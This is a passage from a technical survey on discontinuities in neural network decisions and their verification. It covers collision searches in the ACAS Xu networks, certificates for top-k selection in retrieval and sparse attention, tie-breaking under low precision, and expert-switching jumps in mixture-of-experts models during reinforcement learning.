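In their first attempt, Bak and Tran use a grid spacing of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. They divide the collision states into 1,267,200 cases, each with a specified last advisory. For each case, the verifier goes through these steps:

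1. It runs the motion backward by one second under that advisory. At a constant turn rate the motion is linear and reversible, so this gives exactly the set of earlier states.
2. It lists the grid cells that overlap this set. On each cell it runs the five networks that could have been in use, one for each possible earlier advisory.
3. It keeps the cells where a network gives the required advisory, and repeats the process from there.

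If no cells remain, no flight can end in that collision. If the verifier instead reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a flight that leads from a permitted start to a collision, because the system only becomes active within that distance. Each step again has five possible advisories, but the verifier drops those that the networks would not have given. It also spends no time on flights that end safely.

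A collision in the rounded system could be a side effect of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay each one with unrounded inputs. If the replay produces no collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. A proof of safety applies only to the rounded system, so it would cover a real aircraft only if the aircraft rounded its inputs in the same way.

### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

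Bak and Tran make assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, both speeds are constant and the intruder flies straight. The verifier checks for collisions only once per second, so it could miss one that lasts less than a second. Unlike Clavière and colleagues, Bak and Tran cover all 45 networks and the full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for either aircraft.

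On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. They describe four such flights in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but was too slow to get away |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The ownship was clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it |
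| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The ownship kept turning right until the collision |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the second flight, the system caused the collision. Given the starting values, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship had continued straight.

In the third flight, the advisory changed only twice, from "clear of conflict" to weak right and later to strong right. Both changes came in the same second that the rounded value of τ changed and a different network took over. The switch of network may have caused them, but the record does not prove this because the other inputs were also changing. The final distance was 498.5 feet, which only just counts as a collision.

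The fourth flight involves a jump in one of the network's inputs, the direction to the intruder. This direction is given as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft have hardly moved. The advisory changed from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

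They also looked for conditions under which the system is safe. Using a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the search led to the third flight in the table.

Random testing would probably have missed that flight. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with aircraft at different altitudes and found on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 343 feet per second. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs.

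The four collisions do not contradict the 90.3% that Clavière and colleagues proved, because they involve other speeds and start much farther away.

The unsafe result concerns a neural compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype. It does not show that the ACAS X systems accepted as international standards are unsafe, because those systems choose advisories from the cost table. They also average the costs over the states consistent with the sensor data, weighted by probability, before picking the lowest. The averaging makes the costs less sensitive to small sensor errors, although the final choice is still discontinuous. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce the overall risk of a near-collision. A system can do well on this measure and still cause a collision in a particular encounter, as in the second flight.

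### Rounding as part of the design

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) build the rounding into the controller for two simplified open-source systems, one that issues turn advisories and one that issues climb and descent advisories. They run the networks on every grid point, compare each advisory with the original table, and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the controller rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one, or runs the network if there isn't.

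The networks alone matched the table on 99.65% of grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With the stored corrections, both systems match it on every grid point using only about 5 MB and 234 MB of memory, respectively. Christensen and colleagues also suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly as the angle passes 180 degrees. In ACAS Xu, this would remove the input jump that Bak and Tran suspect in the fourth collision.

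A controller that matches the table can still allow collisions. The original systems interpolate between grid points, whereas this controller gives the same advisory throughout each cell, so its flights can differ from theirs. Showing that these flights are safe still requires analyzing the whole control loop. But the fixed advisory in each cell also makes the backward search possible, so a similar search could help with that analysis.

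## Top-k selection: which items can enter or leave the set

An ACAS Xu network selects one advisory out of five, but many other systems select several items at once. Some language models, for example, read only the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest relevance scores. Argmax is top-k selection with k = 1. For any k, the k-th largest score varies continuously with the scores, but a small change in the scores can change which items are selected.

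If every score changes by at most δ, the k-th largest score, t, also changes by at most δ. The top k items all had scores of at least t, so they still have scores of at least t − δ, and the new k-th largest score must be at least t − δ. Swapping the old and new scores in this argument shows that it is at most t + δ. The k-th largest score therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm, which is why Zhang and colleagues can use sorting as a building block in certified networks.

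The set has no such constant. With scores of 5.0, 4.01 and 4.00 and k = 2, the first two items are selected. Raising the third score by 0.02 moves the second-largest value only from 4.01 to 4.02, but the third item replaces the second in the set.

### Certifying the set and its order

The margin certificate for argmax also works for top-k selection if we measure the gap between the scores at ranks k and k + 1. If every score changes by at most δ, a selected item's score can fall by δ and an unselected item's can rise by δ, so the set stays the same whenever the gap exceeds 2δ. *PAGR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, states this result. A smaller gap can be enough when some scores are more accurate than others. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) proves that the gap only has to exceed the sum of the largest error inside the set and the largest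 error outside it. With errors of up to 0.1 inside and 0.3 outside, a gap above 0.4 is enough, while the 2δ rule would require one above 0.6.

Certifying both the set and its order requires each of the k gaps between consecutive ranks, from ranks 1 and 2 to ranks k and k + 1, to exceed 2δ.

The top-2 set can be stable when the winner isn't, and vice versa. Suppose each score can move by up to δ = 0.3, so the order of two items is certain only if their scores differ by more than 0.6. With scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0, the top-2 set is certain because the second and third scores differ by 2.9, but either of the top two items could be first. With scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, the winner is certain, but the third item could replace the second in the top-2 set.

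### Splitting only the undecided cases

When the gap is too small, a verifier can fall back on a case split. Choosing k items out of n gives a huge number of cases for all but the smallest lists, but most items are usually nowhere near the boundary. Suppose that the verifier has a lower and an upper bound for each score. It can then sort the items into three groups:

1. An item is certainly in if fewer than k other items have upper bounds that reach its lower bound. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this counting test for image classifiers.
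2. An item is certainly out if at least k other items have lower bounds above its upper bound.
3. Every other item is undecided.

If *a* items are certainly in the set and *u* are undecided, the verifier only has to check the ways of filling the remaining *k* − *a* places from the undecided items.

With scores of 5.0, 4.1, 3.9, 3.2 and 1.0, each accurate to ±0.3, the intervals are 4.7 to 5.3, 3.8 to 4.4, 3.6 to 4.2, 2.9 to 3.5 and 0.7 to 1.3. When k = 2, the first item is certainly in the set because no other upper bound reaches 4.7. The fourth and fifth are certainly out because the other three items all have lower bounds above 3.5. The second and third items have overlapping intervals, so either could take the remaining place. This leaves two of the ten possible pairs, the first item with the second or the first with the third.

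Each case also gives the verifier a new inequality. If the third item takes the place, its score must be at least as high as the second item's, so both scores lie between 3.8 and 4.2. The verifier uses these tighter intervals to bound whatever the network computes next.

As with the ACAS Xu advisories, the split may include impossible cases, because separate intervals don't capture how the scores move together. If the second and third scores always rise and fall by the same amount, their difference stays at 0.2 and the third item can never overtake the second. Bounding the difference directly, as with the pairwise constants for argmax, would remove that case. The method also becomes impractical when many scores lie close to the boundary, since twenty undecided items and ten remaining places leave up to 184,756 cases.

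### Certified sets of labels

A classifier can also return a set of labels instead of one. This makes sense for an image that shows two of the classes, or for a leopard that is hard to tell from a jaguar. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, call a network top-k robust at an input if the set of its k highest classes stays the same for every change up to ε. As the scores above show, top-2 robustness is not a weaker requirement than top-1 robustness, although top-2 accuracy is weaker than top-1 accuracy. They therefore define two properties that really are weaker than robustness of a single class:

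- Relaxed top-K robustness holds if the network is top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.
- Affinity robustness holds if the network is top-k robust for some k and the k classes all belong to one of the groups that the designer allows.

Suppose the scores 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0 belong to "leopard", "jaguar" and "bus". With δ = 0.3, the network is relaxed top-2 robust because the top two classes are certain to be leopard and jaguar. It is also affinity robust if the designer allows these two classes to appear together. If the second score belonged to "bus" instead, relaxed robustness would still hold, but affinity robustness would fail unless a group contained both leopards and buses.

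Leino and Fredrikson build both properties into GloRo networks, the classifiers that abstain when they cannot certify a class. For each k up to K, the network compares every selected logit with every unselected one, using a Lipschitz constant for each pair. It abstains only if no k passes. This still takes only one forward pass. However, the constants come from the power method, so the earlier warning about stopping it too soon applies.

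They tested the networks on three image datasets at ε = 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes of land use. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and Tiny-Imagenet also has many fine-grained classes. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images with a certified set that includes the correct label.

| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Abstained |
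|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Single class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: any class with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: as above, with two crop classes added | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% |
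| Tiny-Imagenet | Single class | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-Imagenet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Much of the gain comes from the test being easier, because a set of three labels is more likely to include the correct one. But the relaxed objective also seems to help training. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network certified a single class for 5% of the images on which the standard network abstained.

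The EuroSAT results suggest that some images are hard to certify because they fit more than one class. The standard network abstained on 39% of the highway images. The relaxed network certified 72% of those, often with a set such as "highway" and "annual crop" for a road through a field. Affinity robustness lets the designer accept this kind of ambiguity without accepting all others.

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives an older certificate for a single given label. It averages a classifier over random noise and computes a radius within which that label stays among the top k. Leino and Fredrikson object that the paper's evaluation tracks the correct label, which nobody knows when the system is in use.

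### Retrieving documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents from a collection. An encoder network turns the question and every document into vectors, and the system gives the language model the k documents whose vectors best match the question's. The document at rank k + 1 has no influence on the answer, but a slight rise in its score can add its entire text to the model's input.

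*Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that if all vectors have length 1 and the score is their inner product, moving the question's vector by a distance d changes each score by at most d. The selected set therefore stays the same if the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores exceeds 2d. If the document vectors can each move by d as well, the gap must exceed 4d.

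This lets us judge the effect of changing the number format. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings computed in 32-bit arithmetic with those from two 16-bit formats. The vectors moved by about 0.0006 in FP16 and 0.006 in BF16, which has coarser steps. If the vectors have length 1 and none moves further than that, a gap of about 0.0023 would ensure that switching to FP16 leaves the set unchanged, and BF16 would require a gap of about 0.025. *PAGR* recommends reporting the gap at the boundary along with the scores for this reason. It also notes that a systematically biased encoder can be stable, so a certified set may still contain the wrong documents.

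A gap certificate assumes that the system compares all the documents. Large collections usually rely on an approximate index, which can miss a document no matter how high its score. HNSW, a common approximate index, links similar documents in a graph and searches along the links. Wang and colleagues rebuilt such indexes five times with fixed random seeds and got identical results every time. *ContextNest* (2026) shuffled the order in which documents entered the index. Over 20 repetitions on a collection of 1,060 documents, the retrieved set varied for 40 of 50 queries, and for the worst query the sets overlapped by only 21% on average. The two results are compatible because the graph depends on the insertion order, so a system that rebuilds its index without controlling this order can return different documents for the same query.

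New documents also change the selection without changing any old score. When Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920, roughly 20% of the original top 50 dropped out, and the rest kept their order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so one would expect a loss of this size if they were typical of the collection.

*RobustMask* (2025) certifies rankings against an attacker who replaces words in a document ranked below K. It calls a ranking robust if no such edit can bring the document into the top K. This definition doesn't cover edits to documents already in the top K. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a method of statistical calibration, to certify the quality of what the system retrieves, which doesn't require the set to stay the same.

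### Sparse attention

Top-k selection also occurs inside language models. In ordinary attention, the output for a token is a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the earlier tokens, with weights from a softmax. This takes a lot of computation in a long text, so DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small network, the indexer. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer scores all earlier tokens in 8-bit arithmetic and keeps the top 2,048, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. *HyScale* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that production models such as GLM-5.1 use this design.

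The selection fills 2,048 places at each layer for each token, so there are too many possible sets to enumerate. Bounding how much the selection can change the output is more practical. Let τ be the total softmax weight of the discarded tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves that τ equals the total variation distance between the full and truncated weights, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of tokens. Truncation moves a weight of τ from the discarded tokens to the kept ones, so the output changes by at most τ·D, where D is the largest distance between two value vectors. If τ = 0.02 and D = 5, the error is at most 0.1, whichever tokens the selection drops.

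The jump at a tie can be much smaller still. If the selection keeps the k tokens with the largest attention weights, the last of them has at most 1/k of the total kept weight. Exchanging it for a token with the same weight moves the output by at most D/k, or D/2,048 here. But the indexer only approximates the attention weights, so a token at the selection boundary may have a large attention weight, in which case this smaller bound fails.

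Other methods sample tokens at random to estimate what the selection leaves out. *vAttention* (2025) combines an approximate top-k selection with a random sample of the remaining tokens, and chooses the sample size so that the relative error stays within ε with probability 1 − δ. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) adds random noise to the scores and certifies the error of each attention output in a similar way. The paper warns against presenting this certificate as a guarantee of unchanged model behaviour. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads makes 1,024,000 attention calls while generating 1,000 tokens, so even at δ = 0.001, about a thousand calls could exceed the error bound. A later argmax could also turn a small error into a different token.

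Top-k selection that varies between runs can also disrupt training. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the language model GLM-5, describes reinforcement learning in which one program generates text and another updates the model. If the two programs select different tokens, they assign different probabilities to the same text. With nondeterministic top-k routines, performance collapsed after a few training steps. Switching to a slightly slower deterministic routine solved the problem.

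### Exact ties

Deng and colleagues explain how the same scores can give different sets. Fast routines store candidates in whatever order the processor's parallel threads finish. If several candidates tie at the k-th score, that order determines which ones are kept. The order also affects rounding when attention adds up the values. Sorting all candidates by position would fix both problems, but would take longer than the selection itself. Their routine sorts only the tied candidates, keeps those with the earliest positions, and puts the selected tokens in a fixed order. Two runs on the same inputs then agree bit for bit. The selection still jumps if a tiny change in the inputs breaks the tie, so the routine being deterministic doesn't necessarily make it robust.

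Ties would be rare if scores were real numbers, but low precision makes them common. The sigmoid function turns logits of 7 and 8 into 0.9991 and 0.9997. BF16 rounds both to 1, because its values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on systems that rank text passages. For one model, the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten could vary by 38 percentage points depending on how ties were broken. Computing only the final score in 32-bit arithmetic reduced this range to 1.2 points. On another measure, the same model appeared to beat a competitor by 75.0 to 74.5, but it trailed by 68.4 to 74.2 after averaging over all orders of the tied passages.

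The tie-breaking rule can favour the right answer by accident. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies test lists that contain one relevant product followed by 30 others. A sort that keeps the input order among equal scores puts the relevant product first whenever it ties for the top score. If all 31 tie, it is always in the top ten, although a random order would put it there only 32% of the time. When Guo and colleagues replaced the input order with a fixed pseudorandom one on 30,000 such lists, a quality measure between 0 and 1 fell from 0.85 to 0.17. They chose coarse scores that tie often, so the drop is weak evidence of how common the problem is. With scores that produced ties in only 0.39% of the lists, the quality measure barely changed.

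A tie-breaking rule gives repeatable results only if the values it uses stay the same. The search software Lucene breaks ties by internal document numbers, but Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, found that these numbers change when several threads build the index in parallel. Using the collection's own document identifiers avoids this problem, but looking them up slows the search.

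The tie-breaking rule is part of the function being verified. Leino and Fredrikson define the top-k set as all classes whose logits are at least the k-th largest, so the logits 5, 4 and 4 give a top-2 set with three members, while a deployed system would return two. The gap certificate is safe under either definition because it requires a positive gap. In a case split, the verifier can allow a tie in both neighbouring cases. This is sound for every tie-breaking rule but may include a selection that the system never makes. If the verifier assigns the tie to only one case, the proof may miss a selection that occurs unless the deployed system breaks ties in the same way.

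## Mixture-of-experts routing: where the output jumps and by how much

Mixture-of-experts models use top-k selection to choose which weights a layer uses, whereas sparse attention uses it to choose which tokens a layer attends to. A swap at the selection boundary replaces one sub-network with another, and the two need not give similar outputs for the same token.

### The routed layer and its jump

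Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write out the usual form of the layer. Its input x is the vector that represents one token at that point in the network. The router gives each of the M experts a linear score,

z_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i,

where the vector w_i and the number b_i are learned. Let S(x) be the set of the k experts with the highest scores. A softmax over these k scores gives the gate weights,

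g_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ exp(z_j(x)), where the sum runs over all j in S(x),

and the layer returns the weighted sum

f(x) = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), where the sum runs over all i in S(x).

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The network doesn't run the other experts, so it can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

The scores are linear and each expert is a continuous network, so f can jump only where the set S(x) of selected experts changes. Two selected experts can swap ranks without causing a jump, because their weights vary continuously and are equal at the point where they swap.

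Suppose that expert i is in the set, expert j is not, and their scores meet at the value t. Let C be the sum of exp(z) over the other k − 1 selected experts. Just before the switch, the denominator of the softmax is C + exp(t). Just after it, j has replaced i with the same score, so the denominator is still C + exp(t). The other weights don't change, and j receives exactly the weight that i had, g = exp(t) / (C + exp(t)). All the other terms cancel, which leaves

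jump = g · ‖E_i(x) − E_j(x)‖.

For example, let k = 2 and let the three highest scores be 1.85, 1.00 and 1.00. The top expert has a weight of 0.7, and whichever of the two tied experts is selected gets the remaining 0.3. If the tied experts' outputs are 2 apart, the layer's output jumps by 0.3 · 2 = 0.6 when the selection switches from one to the other, no matter how small the input change that causes the switch.

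An expert at the selection boundary has the lowest score among the selected experts, so its weight is at most 1/k. With eight selected experts, a swap moves the output by at most an eighth of the distance between the two experts' outputs. With k = 1, the softmax has a single term, exp(z)/exp(z) = 1, so the selected expert always has a weight of 1 and the output jumps by the full distance, which is 2 instead of 0.6 in the example.

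Some models apply softmax to all M scores before the selection and do not rescale the k selected weights afterwards. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on router design, uses this form. The jump formula stays the same, but the weights are smaller. In a top-1 layer, two tied experts each have a probability of at most 1/2, so the jump is at most half the distance between their outputs.

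The formula also assumes that the scores used for selection determine the weights. The language model ZAYA1-8B selects one of 16 experts in each routed layer. Its router first adds a bias to each expert's probability to steer tokens away from overused experts (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*). If the weights come from the unbiased probabilities, two experts can tie for selection but have different weights. For example, experts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and biases of 0 and 0.1 tie, and switching from the first to the second changes the weight from 0.5 to 0.4. Even if both experts returned the same vector of norm 10, the output would jump by 1.

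A jump in one layer's output changes the input to the next layer, and this can make later routers switch experts and cause further jumps. If everything after the layer were continuous with Lipschitz constant L, a jump of 0.6 could move the network's output by at most 0.6 · L, but this bound can fail when later routers also switch.

### Counting the routes

| Experts selected | Choices per token and layer | Routes through 16 layers |
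|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 120 | 1.8 × 10³³ |
| 4 of 60 | 487,635 | 1.0 × 10⁹¹ |
| 6 of 64 | 74,974,368 | 1.0 × 10¹²⁶ |
| 8 of 64 | 4,426,165,368 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

The last row describes OLMoE, an open language model with 16 routed layers that Yang and colleagues use in their experiments. The counts are for a single token, and each token in the input takes its own route. Yang and colleagues also train an image model that selects 2 of 16 experts in each of only four layers. That gives 120⁴ = 207,360,000 routes per token. An image is split into 196 patches with one token each, so the whole image has more than 10¹⁶³⁰ possible combinations of routes.

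Most of these routes are impossible for inputs near a given one. As with any top-k selection, a verifier can use bounds on the scores to sort the experts into those that are certainly selected, certainly not selected or undecided. But even one undecided pair of experts per token in each layer of the image model would leave 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check.

### How much of the input space lies near a tie

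Tran Huu and colleagues classify ties by their order. At an order-n tie, n + 1 experts share the score at the selection boundary, so an order-1 tie involves two experts, one selected and one not. Each expert after the first adds one linear equation that x must satisfy, so in a space of D dimensions, the order-n ties lie on flat pieces of dimension D − n. In three dimensions, these are parts of planes for order 1, parts of lines for order 2 and points for order 3.

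All of these pieces have zero volume, and the regions around them are also small because there are finitely many pieces and each is flat. Zero volume alone would not guarantee this, since the rational numbers have zero total length, yet every real number has a rational number arbitrarily close to it. The inputs in a ball of radius R that lie within a distance ε of an order-n tie extend about ε in n directions and up to R in the other D − n, so their share of the ball's volume is proportional to (ε/R)ⁿ when R is large. The ratio of the volume near order-2 ties to the volume near order-1 ties is therefore proportional to ε/R. For small enough ε, nearly all the inputs close to a tie are close to one between just two experts, which the jump formula above covers.

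The result only compares the orders with each other. Many inputs may still be near a tie, because the constants in front of (ε/R)ⁿ grow with the dimension. In a ball with 2,048 dimensions, the width of OLMoE's token vectors, most of the volume lies close to any given plane through the centre. The share within ε of such a plane is about 36 · ε/R, which is 3.6% when ε is one thousandth of the radius. With 64 experts there are 2,016 pairs, each with its own plane, although only part of each plane lies at the selection boundary. The vectors in a trained network don't fill a ball evenly, so how often they come near a tie has to be measured.

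### Random drift and deliberate attack

Tran Huu and colleagues also ask how soon random disturbances change the selected set. They let the input drift as Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk with tiny steps. Let r be the distance from the starting point to the nearest tie, measured in units of how far the drift typically moves in that direction in one unit of time. The probability that the set changes by time t is then at least

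2 · (1 − Φ(r/√t)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. To see why, look only at the nearest boundary and at the movement towards it, which is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. For such a motion, the expression is the exact probability of having covered the distance r by time t. Other boundaries can only make the first change come earlier. With r = 1, the bound is 32% at t = 1, 62% at t = 4 and 92% at t = 100, and it approaches certainty as t grows.

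With probability 1, the first change occurs at an order-1 tie. An order-2 tie would require two independent random movements to reach exact values at the same moment, which has probability zero.

This is a lower bound on the chance of a switch, so it cannot serve as a safety guarantee. Nor is random drift a model of an attacker, as Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge. For linear scores, the distance from x to the tie between experts i and j is

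(z_i(x) − z_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

so a score gap of 0.1 and a weight difference of length 2 put the tie 0.05 away. An attacker who controls the layer's input can move straight there. A random step of the same length in 2,048 dimensions typically covers only about 0.05/√2048, or 0.001, in that direction. An attacker can also skip a nearby tie between two similar experts and aim for one where the outputs are far apart.

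The certified radius of the set S(x) is the smallest of these distances over all pairs of a selected and an unselected expert. This radius is exact, but it applies to the input of one layer. The network's input passes through all the earlier layers, including their routers, before it reaches that layer.

### Noise on the router's input

Yang and colleagues tested how noise changes expert selection in OLMoE models that they had trained on 10 billion tokens. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the router's inputs. If the noise is independent in each of the 2,048 entries, the noise vector has a typical length of about 0.9. They recorded how often the top expert stayed the same and how much the old and new sets of eight experts overlapped. The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

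| Router | Share with the same top expert | Average overlap of the top-8 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9744 | 0.9679 |
| Linear, bounded scores | 0.9853 | 0.9805 |
| X-MoE (cosine scores) | 0.9566 | 0.9683 |
| Low-rank, unbounded scores | 0.6734 | 0.8311 |
| Low-rank, bounded scores | 0.9847 | 0.9915 |

The low-rank routers project each token onto a plane and compare it with one learned vector per expert. With plain dot products as scores, the best expert led the second by only 0.01 on average, so noise changed the top expert for a third of the tokens. The bounded version multiplies the cosine of the angle between the projected token and the expert's vector by factors that limit the influence of their lengths. This raised the average lead to 0.18 and made the router slightly more stable than the ordinary linear one.

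The overlap column is more relevant to the size of jumps. If a new top expert was already among the eight, the set and the output change only slightly. A changed set loses at least one member, which lowers its overlap from 1 to at most 7/9. The linear router's average overlap of 0.9679 therefore implies that at most 14% of its sets changed, and the share is close to 14% if most of those changes were single swaps. At 14%, sets would have changed more than five times as often as the top expert did. For the low-rank router with unbounded scores, the same calculation gives up to 76%.

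"Lipschitz-controlled", the term Yang and colleagues use for their router, describes the scores and not the selection. Smoother scores move ties further from typical inputs, but the selection still jumps when a tie occurs.

### Two programs with the same weights

Rounding differences alone can change many routes. In reinforcement learning like GLM-5's, the inference engine, which generates text, and the training engine, which updates the model, start from the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round differently.

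*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts chosen by an inference engine and a training engine running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. The inference engine answered 2,048 mathematics problems, producing about 20 million tokens, and the training engine then processed the same text. The engines chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions. On average, a token had different experts in about six layers, and 94% of tokens had different experts in at least one. If each layer switched independently at a 10% rate, only 27 layers would be needed to affect 94% of tokens.

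Most switches have little effect on the output, but a few have a large one. Ma and colleagues measured the average effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.0015 between the two engines, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a similar model without experts. Tokens to which one engine gave more than twice the probability that the other did were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in Qwen3-8B.

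Reinforcement learning is sensitive to those few, because each update depends on the ratio between two probabilities, and the updated model then generates the data for the next round. Ma and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a common algorithm, in five settings covering mathematics, programming and two model families. All five runs collapsed after 60 to 120 steps. By the time one run collapsed, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens.

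A deterministic selection routine fixed GLM-5's collapse, but it wouldn't be enough here, because two deterministic engines can still produce different selections if they round differently.

### Replaying the recorded routes

Ma and colleagues propose recording which experts the inference engine selects and making the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still computes its own scores and gate weights over the recorded set, so the router continues to learn. With the set fixed, the layer is continuous, so small rounding differences have only small effects.

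Replay also tests whether the switches cause the mismatch. It reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, which removed almost 90% of the excess over Qwen3-8B's divergence. None of the five training runs collapsed with replay. In the setting that had failed first, the best average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 62.2 to 71.8. Replay added 3.45% to the processing time per token.

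Other corrections can also prevent a collapse. GSPO, an algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens, completed its run without replay and scored 66.8. GRPO with replay scored 68.1, and GSPO with replay scored 69.0. Truncated importance sampling, which reweights each token by the capped ratio of the two engines' probabilities, prevented the collapse in one setting but only delayed it in another.

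It is less clear whether replay is worthwhile when generation and training overlap. In such asynchronous training, the text comes from a slightly older version of the model, so routes differ even without rounding. Washbourne and colleagues used replay in the asynchronous training of ZAYA1-8B and call it the most important stability change specific to a mixture-of-experts model. They combined it with higher precision for sensitive operations such as the router's softmax, and did not report a training run without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's description of its training software, suggests that replay may help little in asynchronous training because mismatch has so many other causes. RadixArk left replay off in its demonstration with the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2. These experiences may differ because ZAYA1-8B sends each token to only one expert per layer, so a switch replaces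 the experts' entire contribution.

The records also take up memory. RadixArk stores one 32-bit number for each expert selected, per layer and per token. With eight experts selected in each of 60 layers, a 32,000-token text needs about 60 MB.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, object to replay for a different reason. An expert that the current router would select, but the recorded route omits, receives no training signal from that token, so replay biases the update relative to the current model. They let the training engine choose its own experts and discard the responses whose routes differ most, 8% of them by default. To measure the difference, they calculate how often each expert was used in each layer over the whole response, take the total variation distance between the two engines' distributions, and average it over the layers. This score can miss switches.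 If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves the opposite way, the totals stay the same and the score is zero.

In asynchronous training, combining this filter with truncated importance sampling beat replay by 4.5 percentage points on two mathematics competitions, and beat importance sampling alone by 5.5 points. When generation and training alternated, with one update per batch, the gain over importance sampling alone was less consistent. The filter raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.9% on a set of logic puzzles and from 71.3% to 72.4% on one competition, but lowered it from 80.0% to 78.5% on the other.

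### Why many switches do little harm

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks changed many routes in V-MoE, an image classifier, without making it less robust than a comparable dense model, one that uses all its weights for every input. V-MoE selects 2 of 32 experts in every second block, and the dense model otherwise has the same architecture. The attacks were small changes to an image, chosen to raise the classification error.

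On unmodified ImageNet photographs, V-MoE was wrong 17.8% of the time and the dense model 19.3%. V-MoE remained more accurate than the dense model over a wide range of attack strengths, even though the attacks changed which experts it selected. In the first block with experts, one minus the average overlap between a token's selected pairs before and after the attack rose to nearly 0.2, and to about 0.5 under a stronger attack. Replacing one expert of a pair lowers the overlap to 1/3, and replacing both lowers it to zero, so a value of 0.5 means that between half and three quarters of the tokens had at least one new expert.

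Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts tend to agree near the boundary between them. If so, g in the jump formula could be large while the distance ‖E_i(x) − E_j(x)‖ stays small. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all versions of their models with more than two experts were about equally accurate under attack, which fits this inference because it suggests that many experts in the larger versions were redundant. But the researchers did not directly measure the distance between the experts' outputs.

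They also argue that experts might help because a network that handles only one kind of input can be simpler. For linear experts with fixed routes, they prove that the experts' Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E, where E is the number of experts. With 32 experts, the constant could at best be reduced by a factor of 5.7. This requires E groups of data in mutually perpendicular directions, one for each expert. If the groups overlap, the advantage shrinks or even reverses.

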